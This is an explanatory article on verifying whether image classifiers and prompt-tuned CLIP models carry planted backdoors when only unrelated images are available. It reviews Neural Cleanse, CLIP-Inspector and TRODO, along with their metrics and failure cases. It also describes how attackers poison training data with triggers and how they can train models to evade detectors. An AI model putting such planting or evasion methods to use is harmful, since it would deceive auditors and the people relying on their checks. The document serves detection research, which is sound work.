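# Checking a model for backdoors with only out-of-distribution data

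## Backdoors, and what a verifier has to work with

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input has a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as expected. Some papers call a backdoor a trojan. Most tests for backdoors start from clean examples of the kind of data the model was trained on. A party checking somebody else's model may have only unrelated or artificial inputs, and it is much less clear what a test can find with those.

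A firm might pay a provider to train a traffic-sign classifier for a driving system. The provider delivers the weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model computes) and a list of class names, but will not release the training images. Before the classifier goes into a car, a verifier, either the firm itself or an auditor it hires, has to decide whether the classifier has a backdoor. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) starts from nearly this situation, in which a developer gets a model from an untrusted third party that does not share the training data.

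Whoever runs the training can plant a backdoor without much difficulty. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) did it by poisoning the training set. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped a small pattern (the trigger) on the copies, labelled them with the class the attacker wants (the target class), and added them to the training set. A network trained on this data learns the ordinary task and also learns that the trigger predicts the target class. In their traffic-sign experiments, the trigger was roughly the size of a Post-it note, and the backdoored networks classified more than 90% of the stop signs that carried it as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

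Measuring accuracy on held-out images fails to expose a backdoor because those images don't contain the trigger. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one backdoored network trained by Gu and colleagues misclassified 0.48% of clean images, against 0.50% for the network without a backdoor. It also gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of the triggered digits. Accuracy can drop a little in harder tasks. In one set of four backdoored models that Wang, Yao and colleagues trained for *Neural Cleanse*, the largest drop was 2.62 percentage points, on a face-recognition task. A buyer would hardly notice that without a clean version of the model for comparison.

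Researchers measure the strength of a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Popovic and colleagues include inputs that already belonged to the target class, while some other papers exclude them. If they are included and there are ten equally common classes, an accurate clean model would have an ASR of about 10% for a trigger that has no effect.

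Backdoors also differ in which inputs they redirect, and this determines which tests can find them. An all-to-one backdoor sends every triggered input to a single target class. An all-to-all backdoor gives each class its own target, such as the next class in the list, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4. A source-specific backdoor works only on inputs from one or a few classes, as with the stop signs above. Semantic backdoors fit this scheme badly because their trigger is the content of the picture, so they need no added pattern. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which the attacker has added a set of unrelated natural images to one class.

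### What the verifier holds

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts detection into three tasks. Whoever holds the training set can search it for poisoned examples before training, and whoever operates a deployed model can screen each input as it arrives. The third task is to judge the model as a whole before deployment. This is the task for the firm in the example, which can do nothing about the training set and does not want to wait for an attacker to use the trigger. Its judgement has to rest on evidence, since no test can prove in general that a backdoor is absent.

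The verifier's options depend first on its access to the model. With the weights (white-box access), it can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, and use them to search for a trigger. With queries only (black-box access), it can run inputs and look at the outputs. Popovic and colleagues assume black-box access and search by simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate trigger and keeps those that help. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that don't help, to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum.

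The verifier can search every output of an ordinary classifier without knowing the class names. CLIP, however, classifies an image by comparing it with short texts that describe the classes, so Jindal and colleagues assume that the verifier has a list of possible target classes.

Some verifiers also have reference models, which they know to be clean or backdoored. In the scenario of Berta and colleagues, a consumer-protection authority poses as an ordinary customer, gives a provider a dataset and a training recipe, and compares the model it gets back with fewer than 30 models that it trained itself. Two earlier methods needed more than 1,000. But this authority has the complete clean training set. When a provider refuses to share its training data, the verifier also cannot train clean reference models on that data.

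That leaves the probe inputs, which the verifier feeds to the model during the test. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences and describes a trusted set of clean held-out samples as a standard assumption of the literature. Other recent work still makes this assumption. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes a contest whose entrants got the model's parameters and clean samples amounting to 1% of the training set. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a detector that needs a small clean sample and statistics of the training data.

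A verifier without such a sample may have real images from somewhere else, synthetic inputs, or only the model itself. Jindal and colleagues use 1,000 unlabelled photographs from the public collection Open Images, none of them from the classes under test. What data a verifier can get depends on the task. The firm could perhaps photograph traffic signs itself, but medical scans or faces like those in a private collection are much harder to get.

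### Out of distribution, relative to what?

In-distribution data comes from the same distribution as the clean training data of the model under test, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter definition. A distribution is OOD with respect to a reference distribution if, for any tolerance above zero, some region holds all but that much of its probability and at most that much of the reference distribution's. The paper's example is a photograph of a car, which is OOD for a dataset of animals.

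The definition includes "with respect to" because a dataset is OOD only relative to the data a model learned from. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with ten and a hundred classes, as OOD data for each other. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, is a clearer example. Zhang and colleagues class it as far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 model, but Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, class it as in-distribution data with a changed appearance for an MNIST model, because both sets show the digits from 0 to 9. A result obtained "with SVHN as OOD data" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model under test learned from.

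The SVHN case also shows that data can change in two ways, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as separate axes. Under semantic shift, new classes appear, such as a bicycle shown to a model that has no bicycle class. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when a model trained on daytime images is used at night. Work on OOD detection usually counts only new classes as OOD, because a blurred dog is still a dog and the classifier should recognise it.

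This convention is a little awkward for a verifier. X-rays of the same disease from another hospital did not come from the training distribution, whatever they are called, and they may be all the verifier has. They are still far more useful than photographs of fabric, because each X-ray has a right answer and the verifier can check whether the model gives it. If the verifier shows an apple to a CIFAR-10 model, whose classes include airplane, bird and truck, there is no right answer to check. A report of a test on OOD data should therefore state whether the classes changed, the appearance changed, or both.

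OOD data is called near if it resembles the training data and far if it does not, but the dividing line varies between papers. *COOkeD* (2025) classes a dataset as near if only its classes are new, and as far if its appearance also differs a lot. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues go by content, counting other object photographs as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover too much for content to settle the question, so there they go by how hard each dataset is for existing OOD detectors to distinguish from ImageNet. That criterion was made for OOD detection, and a dataset that is hard to tell from ImageNet is not necessarily a good substitute for it when looking for a trigger.

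### Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for a small input change that makes a model assign many inputs to one class. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, is the method that later work adapts or uses as a baseline, and it clearly shows where trigger inversion uses clean images.

Wang and colleagues' method relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to its target class. In a clean model, it takes a large change to push images of all the other classes into class A. If A is the target of a backdoor, a change no larger than the trigger is enough. The method therefore searches for the smallest change that works for each class, then checks whether one class needs an unusually small change.

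A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ is an image with the colours of the trigger, and the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. Applied to an image $x$, they give

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c}$$

where $i,j$ is the position and $c$ the colour channel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel as it was and a value of 1 replaces it. Writing $A(x, m, \Delta)$ for the altered image, $f$ for the model and $y_t$ for the class under examination, the search solves

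$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\, |m| \quad \text{for } x \in X$$

The first term is the classification loss $\ell$, which is low when the model classifies the altered images as $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask values (the $L_1$ norm), which is low when the trigger is small. The weight $\lambda$ balances them, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the model classifies more than 99% of the altered images as $y_t$.

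The verifier repeats this for every class and gets one mask size per class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten classes give 12, 50, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70 and 75. The median is 61, and the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 6.5. The method multiplies this by 1.4826 to put it on the scale of a standard deviation, which gives about 9.6. The class with 12 is 49 below the median, so its anomaly index is 49/9.6, or about 5. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, since an unusually large mask is not a sign of a shortcut.

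In the main experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The recovered triggers were often close to the real ones. On MNIST, for example, the attacker's square had a mask size of 16, and the search returned a trigger with a mask size of 12.

The method's limits follow from its design. On a traffic-sign model with 32 × 32 images, triggers larger than 14 × 14 pixels gave masks as large as those of clean classes. Once more than 8 of the model's 43 classes had backdoors, the outlier rule mostly failed, because it only compares the classes with each other. Finding source-specific backdoors requires searching each pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. An all-to-all backdoor looks even harder to detect, since the triggered inputs don't all go to one class and no class stands out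 from the rest.

The clean images are the set $X$. They are the starting points that the trigger has to move, and the search measures a trigger's success on them. They also set the scale for the innocent classes, because a mask of size 60 is meaningful only if it measures how far real members of other classes lie from this one. Wang and colleagues found that half of the test set worked as well as the training set. The loss doesn't use the images' true labels, so the basic search could run on unlabelled images. The formula also allows a verifier to fill $X$ with pictures of something else entirely, but it is unclear what the resulting mask sizes would mean.

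### Counting errors

A test that judges models can miss a backdoored one or accuse a clean one. The detection rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean models that it flags. Here is an invented result for 50 models:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Clean models | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The detection rate is 36/40, or 90%, and the false alarm rate is 3/10, or 30%. Accuracy is 43/50, or 86%, but flagging every model would achieve 80%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of models in the experiment, so the two rates are more informative. Papers often omit the false alarm rate. Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss what a defence does when the model is clean.

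Both rates depend on a threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. If three backdoored models score 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 and two clean ones score 1.2 and 1.8, the backdoored model scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An uninformative score gives 0.5. Papers on OOD detection also report AUROC, but they compute it over images, so a high value there does not show that a method can tell clean models from backdoored ones.

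A verifier checking a single model needs a threshold, however high the AUROC. Berta and colleagues use their reference models to choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate (0.6 in the table). Neural Cleanse uses a fixed threshold of 2, so it needs no reference models. The rationale is that if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution, a class beyond this threshold has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier.

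That reasoning holds for one class at a time. If the mask sizes of a clean model were independent draws from a normal distribution, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling below the line, and the rule would flag at least one class in about 63% of clean models with 43 classes. Real mask sizes are not normally distributed, and the rule produced fewer false alarms than this on the clean models of Wang and colleagues. But in their backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it flagged the backdoor's target class and wrongly flagged 23 others.

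## Searching for a trigger on unrelated images

A verifier without clean images can run trigger inversion on whatever photographs it has. The result is meaningful only if three conditions hold. The trigger must work on nearly any image, not only on images like the training data. A search on unrelated images must be able to find the trigger or a substitute with the same effect. The same search must also do much worse on clean models, or the verifier would flag those too.

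Jindal and colleagues based their detector, CLIP-Inspector, on this argument, and it identified most of the backdoored models they tested. However, each of the three assumptions has known exceptions, and these would affect any method of this kind.

### Does the trigger work on any image?

Poisoning trains a network on many images that contain the same trigger but otherwise vary. The easiest thing to learn from them is probably a response to the trigger alone, which should carry over to other images.

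In at least one attack, the trigger carries over almost perfectly to unrelated images. In *BadCLIP*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) planted a backdoor in CLIP using ImageNet photographs, then tested the same trigger on ten other datasets, including textures, satellite images and photographs of food. The ASR averaged 99.98%. It was at least 99.7% on four variants of ImageNet, one of them made up of sketches.

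Two other results in the same paper show that this is a property of the attack and not of backdoors in general. In BadCLIP, the trigger changes both CLIP's representation of the image and its representation of the class descriptions. When Bai and colleagues fixed the descriptions, so that the trigger could act only through the image, the ASR was 95.31% on the classes used in training and 2.21% on other classes. (The list of class names also changed between the two tests, so the new images may not be the whole reason.)

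They also tried BadEncoder, an earlier attack that retrains CLIP's image encoder on extra images. With 5,000 images from STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the trigger had an ASR of 92.47% on STL-10. With 5,000 house numbers from SVHN instead, the ASR on STL-10 was 11.45%, about what a trigger with no effect would get. A verifier who tested the second model on STL-10 photographs with the attacker's exact trigger would therefore have seen almost no effect.

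Some attackers plant a source-specific backdoor, whose trigger works only on images of a chosen class, such as stop signs. A search that uses photographs of dogs and kitchens won't find it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) searches for changes that make the model assign images of one class to another, but it starts from clean images of the first class, which this verifier doesn't have. The verifier could sort its unrelated photographs by the class the model assigns to them and search each group separately. But the trigger may not have the same effect on a photograph that the model mistakes for a stop sign as it has on a real stop sign.

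With sample-specific triggers, the attacker computes a new trigger for each image. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes one such attack, designed so that a trigger made for one image does not work on another. There is then no single pattern that works on many images, so a search for one can't succeed, whichever images it uses. Tao and colleagues instead replace the fixed mask and pattern with functions that compute them from the image, and search for those functions. They still fit the functions to clean images, so the data problem remains.

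### Finding a substitute

Any small change that sends most images to the target class will expose the shortcut, so the search doesn't have to recover the attacker's exact trigger. The important question is how much the result depends on the images used in the search. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on clean models.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single barely visible change can make an ordinary classifier misclassify almost any natural image it is added to. Computing such a perturbation is much like trigger inversion, except that the classifier has no planted backdoor. The paper's perturbation causes errors but doesn't control which class the model outputs. A targeted version, which makes the model assign the images to a chosen class, is closer to what a verifier searches for.

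Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, computed targeted perturbations without the original training data. They first compared a network's class scores for an image, a perturbation, and the sum of the two. The scores for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the image. They argue from this that the image acts as background noise, and that the search needs images only to make the perturbation robust to varied backgrounds. If so, what the images show shouldn't matter much.

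To test this, they computed perturbations for eight target classes on five ImageNet networks. They used either ImageNet's training images or images from one of three other collections, two of everyday objects and one of scenes. They then measured how often the perturbations sent ImageNet test images to the target class. On GoogLeNet, the rate was between 58.9% and 60.0% for all four collections. Results on the other networks were also close across collections. Plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the choice of images matters to some extent.

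Other work on clean models supports this. *Dominant Patterns* (2021) computed perturbations from unrelated photographs and from generated images, and they fooled networks about as often as perturbations made with the original data. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) found that untargeted perturbations computed on two different photograph collections look very similar.

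In *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, Sun and Kolter (2023) recover planted triggers using only one clean image. They smooth the classifier, which roughly means averaging its output over noisy copies of the input, and then change the image step by step towards the target class. On backdoored ImageNet classifiers, the recovered triggers had an attack success rate close to 100%. This shows that a search can succeed with little data from the training distribution, but it isn't direct evidence about unrelated images, because the starting image was an ordinary clean one.

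Every search also assumes something about the form of the trigger, such as a small patch or a faint pattern over the whole image, even when clean data is available. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier inversion methods for such assumptions, because the methods do not generalise to triggers of other forms. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that a technique that works against one attack may fail against another.

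### Shortcuts in clean models

The perturbation results support searching on unrelated images, but they count against the claim that clean models resist the search. Zhang and colleagues attacked networks that had no backdoors, and a single faint pattern still made most of them assign more than half of all images to a chosen class.

Tao and colleagues searched systematically for such weaknesses in 56 normally trained models from the internet. They found 315 fixed transformations that worked like triggers, with at least one in every model. They call these natural backdoors, although nobody planted them. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels made the model assign 93.82% of the validation images to one class. The planted trigger they compare it with, in a different model, was larger, at about 48 × 48 pixels.

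An attacker could exploit these weaknesses, so a buyer may well want to know about them. But if the buyer is checking whether the provider planted a backdoor, each one is a possible false alarm.

The assumption about clean models can therefore hold only in a weaker, relative form. If the verifier limits the size of the change and the length of the search, the search should succeed for a planted target class and mostly fail for the others. The result depends heavily on these limits. Zhang and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by up to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255 and ran the search for 1,000 steps, while CLIP-Inspector allows a change of up to 4 and takes 32 steps.

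### How CLIP-Inspector works

CLIP compares pictures with class descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", by turning both into vectors with an image encoder and a text encoder. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a new task by replacing the words around the class name with learned vectors, without changing either encoder. In the variant that Jindal and colleagues study, a small two-layer network, called the meta-network, computes part of this replacement from the picture, so the class descriptions differ between pictures.

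A malicious provider can train the meta-network to react to a trigger that hardly changes the image's own vector. The meta-network then gives nearly the same output for all triggered images, which shifts the class descriptions until the target class fits best. Jindal and colleagues observed this clustering of outputs on OOD images, which helps explain why the BadCLIP trigger transfers so well.

CLIP-Inspector examines one candidate class at a time. For class $c$, it looks for a perturbation $\delta$, a pattern that it adds to every picture in the set $D$ of unrelated images, by solving

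$$\min_{\delta}\ -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \Big[\, l_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c' \neq c} l_{c'}(x+\delta) \Big] \quad \text{with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}$$

Here $l_c$ is the model's score for class $c$, based on the similarity between the picture and the class description. The bracket is the score for class $c$ minus the highest score among the other classes, so the loss is negative when this difference is positive on average. Colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, and the condition on the right limits the change at every pixel to 4 of the 255 colour steps. Neural Cleanse instead penalises the area of a trigger, which suits a sticker but not a faint pattern spread over the whole picture.

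The search starts with a random pattern and makes one pass through 1,000 Open Images photographs in batches of 32, which takes 32 steps. After each step, it sets any value past the limit back to the limit. It records the average loss during the pass, then measures the finished pattern's attack success rate (ASR) on held-out images.

A planted target class should have a high ASR and a low loss. To combine them, the method turns each into a z-score, the distance from the average over all candidate classes in units of the standard deviation, and subtracts one from the other:

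$$S(c) = z_{\text{ASR}}(c) - z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

It then standardises the values of $S$ in the same way and flags the model if the largest result is at least 2. Like the outlier rule of Neural Cleanse, this test compares each class with the model's other classes, so it uses no reference model.

The choice of loss makes some difference. In a comparison on BadCLIP models for four datasets, triggers recovered with the margin loss had an average ASR of 91.09% for the target class, compared with 81.45% for ordinary classification loss and 77.66% for maximising the target class's score. The average for the other classes was about 5% with all three losses.

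### How well it did

For each of ten datasets, Jindal and colleagues tuned one clean model and four models with backdoors, each from a different attack. BadCLIP adds a faint pattern to the whole picture, Blended mixes in clearly visible noise, WaNet slightly warps the picture, and SIBA makes small changes to about 3% of the pixels.

For Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, they report how well the recovered triggers worked. The table shows the ASR for the class that the attacks targeted and for the most successful other class, which follows from the differences they give:

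| Model | Targeted class | Best other class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.5% | 33.9% |
| BadCLIP | 94.7% | 28.5% |
| Blended | 99.0% | 26.3% |
| SIBA | 92.7% | 26.9% |
| WaNet | 73.3% | 22.7% |

With the same images and limits, the search made much more progress toward the planted class than toward any other, which supports the argument. The results for Blended and WaNet also show that the search can work by finding a substitute for the real trigger. It could not have found either original, since the Blended trigger changes colour values by 40 steps or more, ten times what the search allows, and WaNet warps the image instead of adding a pattern.

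CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, an accuracy of 94%, with an AUROC of 0.973. Flagging every model would have been 80% accurate, since 40 of the 50 had backdoors. CLIP-Inspector missed two of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the 10 clean ones, so its detection rate was 95% and its false alarm rate was 10%.

The false alarm rate is the weak point of this evidence because it was estimated from only ten clean models. With one false alarm in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 45%. The AUROC also depends on those ten models, and each accounts for a tenth of the comparisons.

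The method detected backdoors in 38 models but identified the target class in only 37 of them. The counts by dataset and by attack imply that the exception was the WaNet model for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where the method missed the target and flagged another class instead. This still counts as a correct detection because the model had a backdoor.

On the same models and images, Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than guessing, and Pixel Backdoor had 0.687. Neural Cleanse identified 4 of the 40 target classes and wrongly flagged 140 innocent ones. Pixel Backdoor identified 24 and wrongly flagged 55. CLIP-Inspector wrongly flagged 3. Neural Cleanse and Pixel Backdoor both favor triggers that change few pixels, but three of the four attacks alter the whole image, so the poor results shouldn't be blamed on the unrelated images. Bai and colleagues had already found that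 a BadCLIP model for Caltech101 passed Neural Cleanse with scores like those of a clean model.

Some evidence also suggests that the recovered triggers have the same effect inside the model as the real ones. When Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on correctly labelled pictures carrying the recovered trigger, the ASR of the attacker's trigger fell from 84.4% to 6.1% on average. Fine-tuning on clean pictures alone reduced it only to 64.6%, and using a trigger recovered for the wrong class reduced it to 47.0%. This repair needs labelled clean data, so a verifier that has only unrelated images cannot use it.

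The method may also work outside prompt tuning. Jindal and colleagues planted Blended-style backdoors in CLIP's image encoder, without a meta-network, and the unchanged method found all three that they report. An attacker who knows the method can train the model to ignore near copies of the trigger. When Jindal and colleagues tried this, the attack became weaker, and CLIP-Inspector still flagged most of the backdoored models. They did not test semantic backdoors.

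### Unrelated images against the real thing

Jindal and colleagues repeated the search on BadCLIP models with in-distribution images to measure what the verifier loses by using unrelated ones. The recovered trigger's average ASR was 98.6% with in-distribution images and 95.3% with Open Images. They describe the effect as small, and for most datasets it is. But using Open Images lowered the ASR from 99.0% to 83.7% for UCF101, which consists of frames from videos of human actions, and from 89.6% to 80.4% for DTD, a set of textures. For EuroSAT, the ASR rose slightly, from 98.8% to 99.6%, even though satellite images have little in common with ordinary photographs.

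All of these models were backdoored with BadCLIP, whose trigger carries over to other datasets unusually well. The comparison does not include Blended, SIBA or WaNet models. It also compares the ASR of recovered triggers, and a drop in ASR doesn't necessarily change whether the method flags a model as backdoored. The method caught the UCF101 model, among others.

The number of images appears to matter more:

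| Unrelated images | Average ASR | UCF101 | Flowers102 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 500 | 89.2% | 53.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 95.3% | 83.7% | 100% | 99.7% |

Based on this, Jindal and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images. But the search goes through the images only once, so fewer images also mean fewer steps. If the batch size stayed at 32, then 500 images gave 16 steps and 100 images gave only 4. In another of their experiments, the search used 1,000 images in batches of 64, which also gives 16 steps, and the average ASR was 88.5%, almost the same as with 500 images. Much of the drop in ASR may therefore come from taking fewer steps rather than from having fewer images. It would be worth testing how much of the drop a verifier with only 100 images could recover by going through them ten times. More steps would also give the search more time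 to find shortcuts in clean models, so the verifier would have to check the false alarm rate again.

### Where it failed

The false alarm came from the clean model for FGVC, a dataset of aircraft types that are hard to tell apart. The missed backdoors were in a WaNet model for DTD and a BadCLIP model for EuroSAT. The clean models for these three datasets had the lowest accuracy on classes left out of tuning, between 32% and 50%. Jindal and colleagues conclude that the gap between planted and innocent classes shrinks when the model distinguishes the classes poorly.

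The EuroSAT case fits this explanation. The search recovered a trigger with an ASR of 99.6% in the comparison above. The target would have stood out if the other classes had stayed near zero, but the method missed it. This suggests that some non-target classes were also easy to reach, in which case the assumption about shortcuts failed within a single model.

EuroSAT also has few classes, which makes the threshold of 2 harder to reach. The largest possible z-score among $n$ values is $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 7 for the 50 candidate classes that the method normally examines. The reported totals imply only ten candidate classes for EuroSAT, so the maximum there is 3, and a second easy class can be enough to push the target's z-score below the threshold.

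Jindal and colleagues add that a model with such poor accuracy would not be worth backdooring. This is convincing for FGVC, where the clean model reached only 37% accuracy even on the classes used in tuning. It is less convincing for EuroSAT, where the backdoored model that the method missed had 91% accuracy on the tuning classes. A customer who cares about those classes would have good reason to use that model.

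### How foreign are the images to CLIP?

The Open Images photographs are OOD relative to the data used in prompt tuning, but perhaps not relative to CLIP's pretraining data. Bai and colleagues note that CLIP's encoders were pretrained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Open Images also comes from the web, so the pretraining set probably contained many similar pictures, and perhaps some of the same ones.

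Prompt tuning leaves the encoders unchanged, so the meta-network receives its input from an encoder that already handles such photographs well. The features of a network trained from scratch on chest X-rays may not respond sensibly to a photograph of a kitchen. The results for EuroSAT and DTD don't settle this, because the tuning data is unusual but the encoder and the probe images are the same as before. A more demanding test would use images unlike those in both pretraining and prompt tuning, or apply the same search to a classifier without broad pretraining.

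### The threshold of 2

A threshold of 2 raises the same problem here as in Neural Cleanse. If the 50 scores of a clean model were independent normal draws, the method would flag about 68% of clean models.

In the experiment, the method flagged one of ten models. The clean models' largest scores averaged 0.74, whereas the largest of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.2. So either the scores were not normally distributed, or something other than the score kept the clean models below the threshold.

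In their supplement, Jindal and colleagues treat one backdoored model's score as invalid because its recovered trigger had an ASR below 50%. Requiring an ASR of at least 50% before flagging a model could protect clean models well, because a high z-score shows only that one class is easier to reach than the rest. In the clean Caltech101 model, the best class reached an ASR of 33.9%, so this requirement would clear the model whatever its z-score.

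It is unclear whether the main experiment used the condition. The published algorithm only compares the score with the threshold. In the same supplementary table, another model counts as detected even though its recovered trigger also had an ASR below 50%. If the condition did apply throughout, some class of the clean FGVC model must have met it, because the method flagged that model.

The protection would also depend on the limits of the search. Zhang and colleagues allowed a larger change and about thirty times as many steps, and their perturbations passed 50% on most of their clean networks. A verifier that relaxes the limits to catch stronger triggers therefore can't assume that 50% still separates clean models from backdoored ones.

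Jindal and colleagues examined at most 50 classes per model and always included the attacker's target. A real verifier doesn't know the target and would have to search all 1,000 classes of an ImageNet model. Searching 50 classes took Jindal and colleagues just under an hour, so searching 1,000 could take most of a day on one graphics processor. With 1,000 normal scores, at least one would almost certainly exceed 2.

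They suggest choosing the threshold on a small set of clean and backdoored models where possible, and using the fixed threshold only for runs with the same number of classes and images. For prompt-tuned CLIP, this is realistic even without the provider's data, because the encoders are public and tuning takes few images. A verifier can tune clean models on public datasets and count how many the test flags.

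## Testing how easily confidence rises on unrelated images

CLIP-Inspector looks for one pattern that sends many images to the same class, so it is unlikely to detect all-to-all backdoors or sample-specific triggers. A verifier can instead change each unrelated image separately, trying to make the model more confident in any class, and measure how far the confidence rises. A large rise counts as a sign of a backdoor.

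Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, turned this idea into a test called TRODO. They argue that a backdoored network has overfitted to its trigger while staying accurate on ordinary inputs, and that this distorts its decision boundary, the border between the inputs it assigns to different classes. The distortion creates "blind spots", regions far from the clean training data where the network is still confident. A small change to an unrelated image should be enough to push it into a blind spot, so the change should raise confidence more in a backdoored network than in a clean one.

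To check this, they first added the real triggers from eight attacks to OOD inputs, including random noise. The backdoored models became much more confident than a clean one did, so for these attacks the response to the trigger extends well beyond the training data. But the verifier doesn't have the trigger and has to search for higher confidence instead, so the test also needs that search to find a blind spot rather than one of the ordinary weaknesses that clean models have too.

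The size of the blind spots may also depend on the attacker. Researchers at Indiana University, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), suggest that heavy training on triggered inputs can make a model overestimate how common such inputs are, which fits the overfitting argument. They also describe an ideal case in which a backdoored model differs from a clean one only on inputs with the trigger. TRODO should be able to find less as an attacker gets closer to that ideal.

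### Measuring the rise

A classifier with $k$ classes computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the largest of them is the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

The MSP is at least $1/k$, which is its value when all classes get the same score. Researchers often use it as a simple OOD detector because classifiers tend to be more confident about familiar inputs.

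Suppose a ten-class model gives a distorted photograph a logit of 1 for one class and 0 for the other nine. The MSP is $e/(e+9)$, or 0.23. If a small perturbation raises the first logit to 2.2, the MSP becomes 0.50, a rise of 0.27. If a perturbation of the same size raises that logit to 5 in another model with the same starting logits, the MSP becomes 0.94, a rise of 0.71, which makes the second model more suspicious.

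TRODO averages this rise over many pictures. If the verifier has a few clean samples similar to the training data, TRODO distorts them to get near-OOD pictures. If the verifier has no such samples, a version called TRODO-Zero starts from Tiny ImageNet, a public collection of small photographs in 200 classes. According to the paper, TRODO-Zero uses about 1,000 of these photographs.

The distortions are elastic warping, rotation, and cutting out a piece and pasting it elsewhere, applied in random order. They are necessary because Tiny ImageNet shares some subjects with common training sets such as CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 model might already be confident about an undistorted photograph of a truck, which would leave little room for its confidence to rise.

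The verifier then perturbs each distorted picture $x$ in ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to construct adversarial examples:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \text{MSP}(x^{t})\big)\Big)$$

The gradient shows whether making a pixel brighter or darker would raise the MSP, and each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the helpful direction. If the total change exceeds the limit $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings it back to the limit. With $x_i^*$ for the final version of picture $x_i$, the score of a model $f$ is

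$$S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\text{MSP}_f(x_i^*) - \text{MSP}_f(x_i)\Big]$$

TRODO's search doesn't require a target class, so the verifier doesn't have to run it separately for each one. However, it produces only a score, and a high score doesn't show what the backdoor does. CLIP-Inspector, by contrast, gives the verifier a suspected class and a trigger to test.

### What TRODO-Zero still needs

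A large enough perturbation will make any model confident about any image, so the choice of $\epsilon$ is crucial. Mirzaei and colleagues choose it by looking for the smallest perturbation that raises a clean reference model's average MSP on the distorted pictures from about $1/k$ to 0.5, a value they take to be near the decision boundary.

TRODO's accuracy is sensitive to the choice of 0.5. In the TRODO paper's own tests on MNIST models, accuracy was 91.2% with 0.5, 74.8% with 0.3 and 75.6% with 0.7. Of the seven values tested, 0.5 was the best for four of the five datasets, but a verifier with no backdoored models to practise on could not have found this out.

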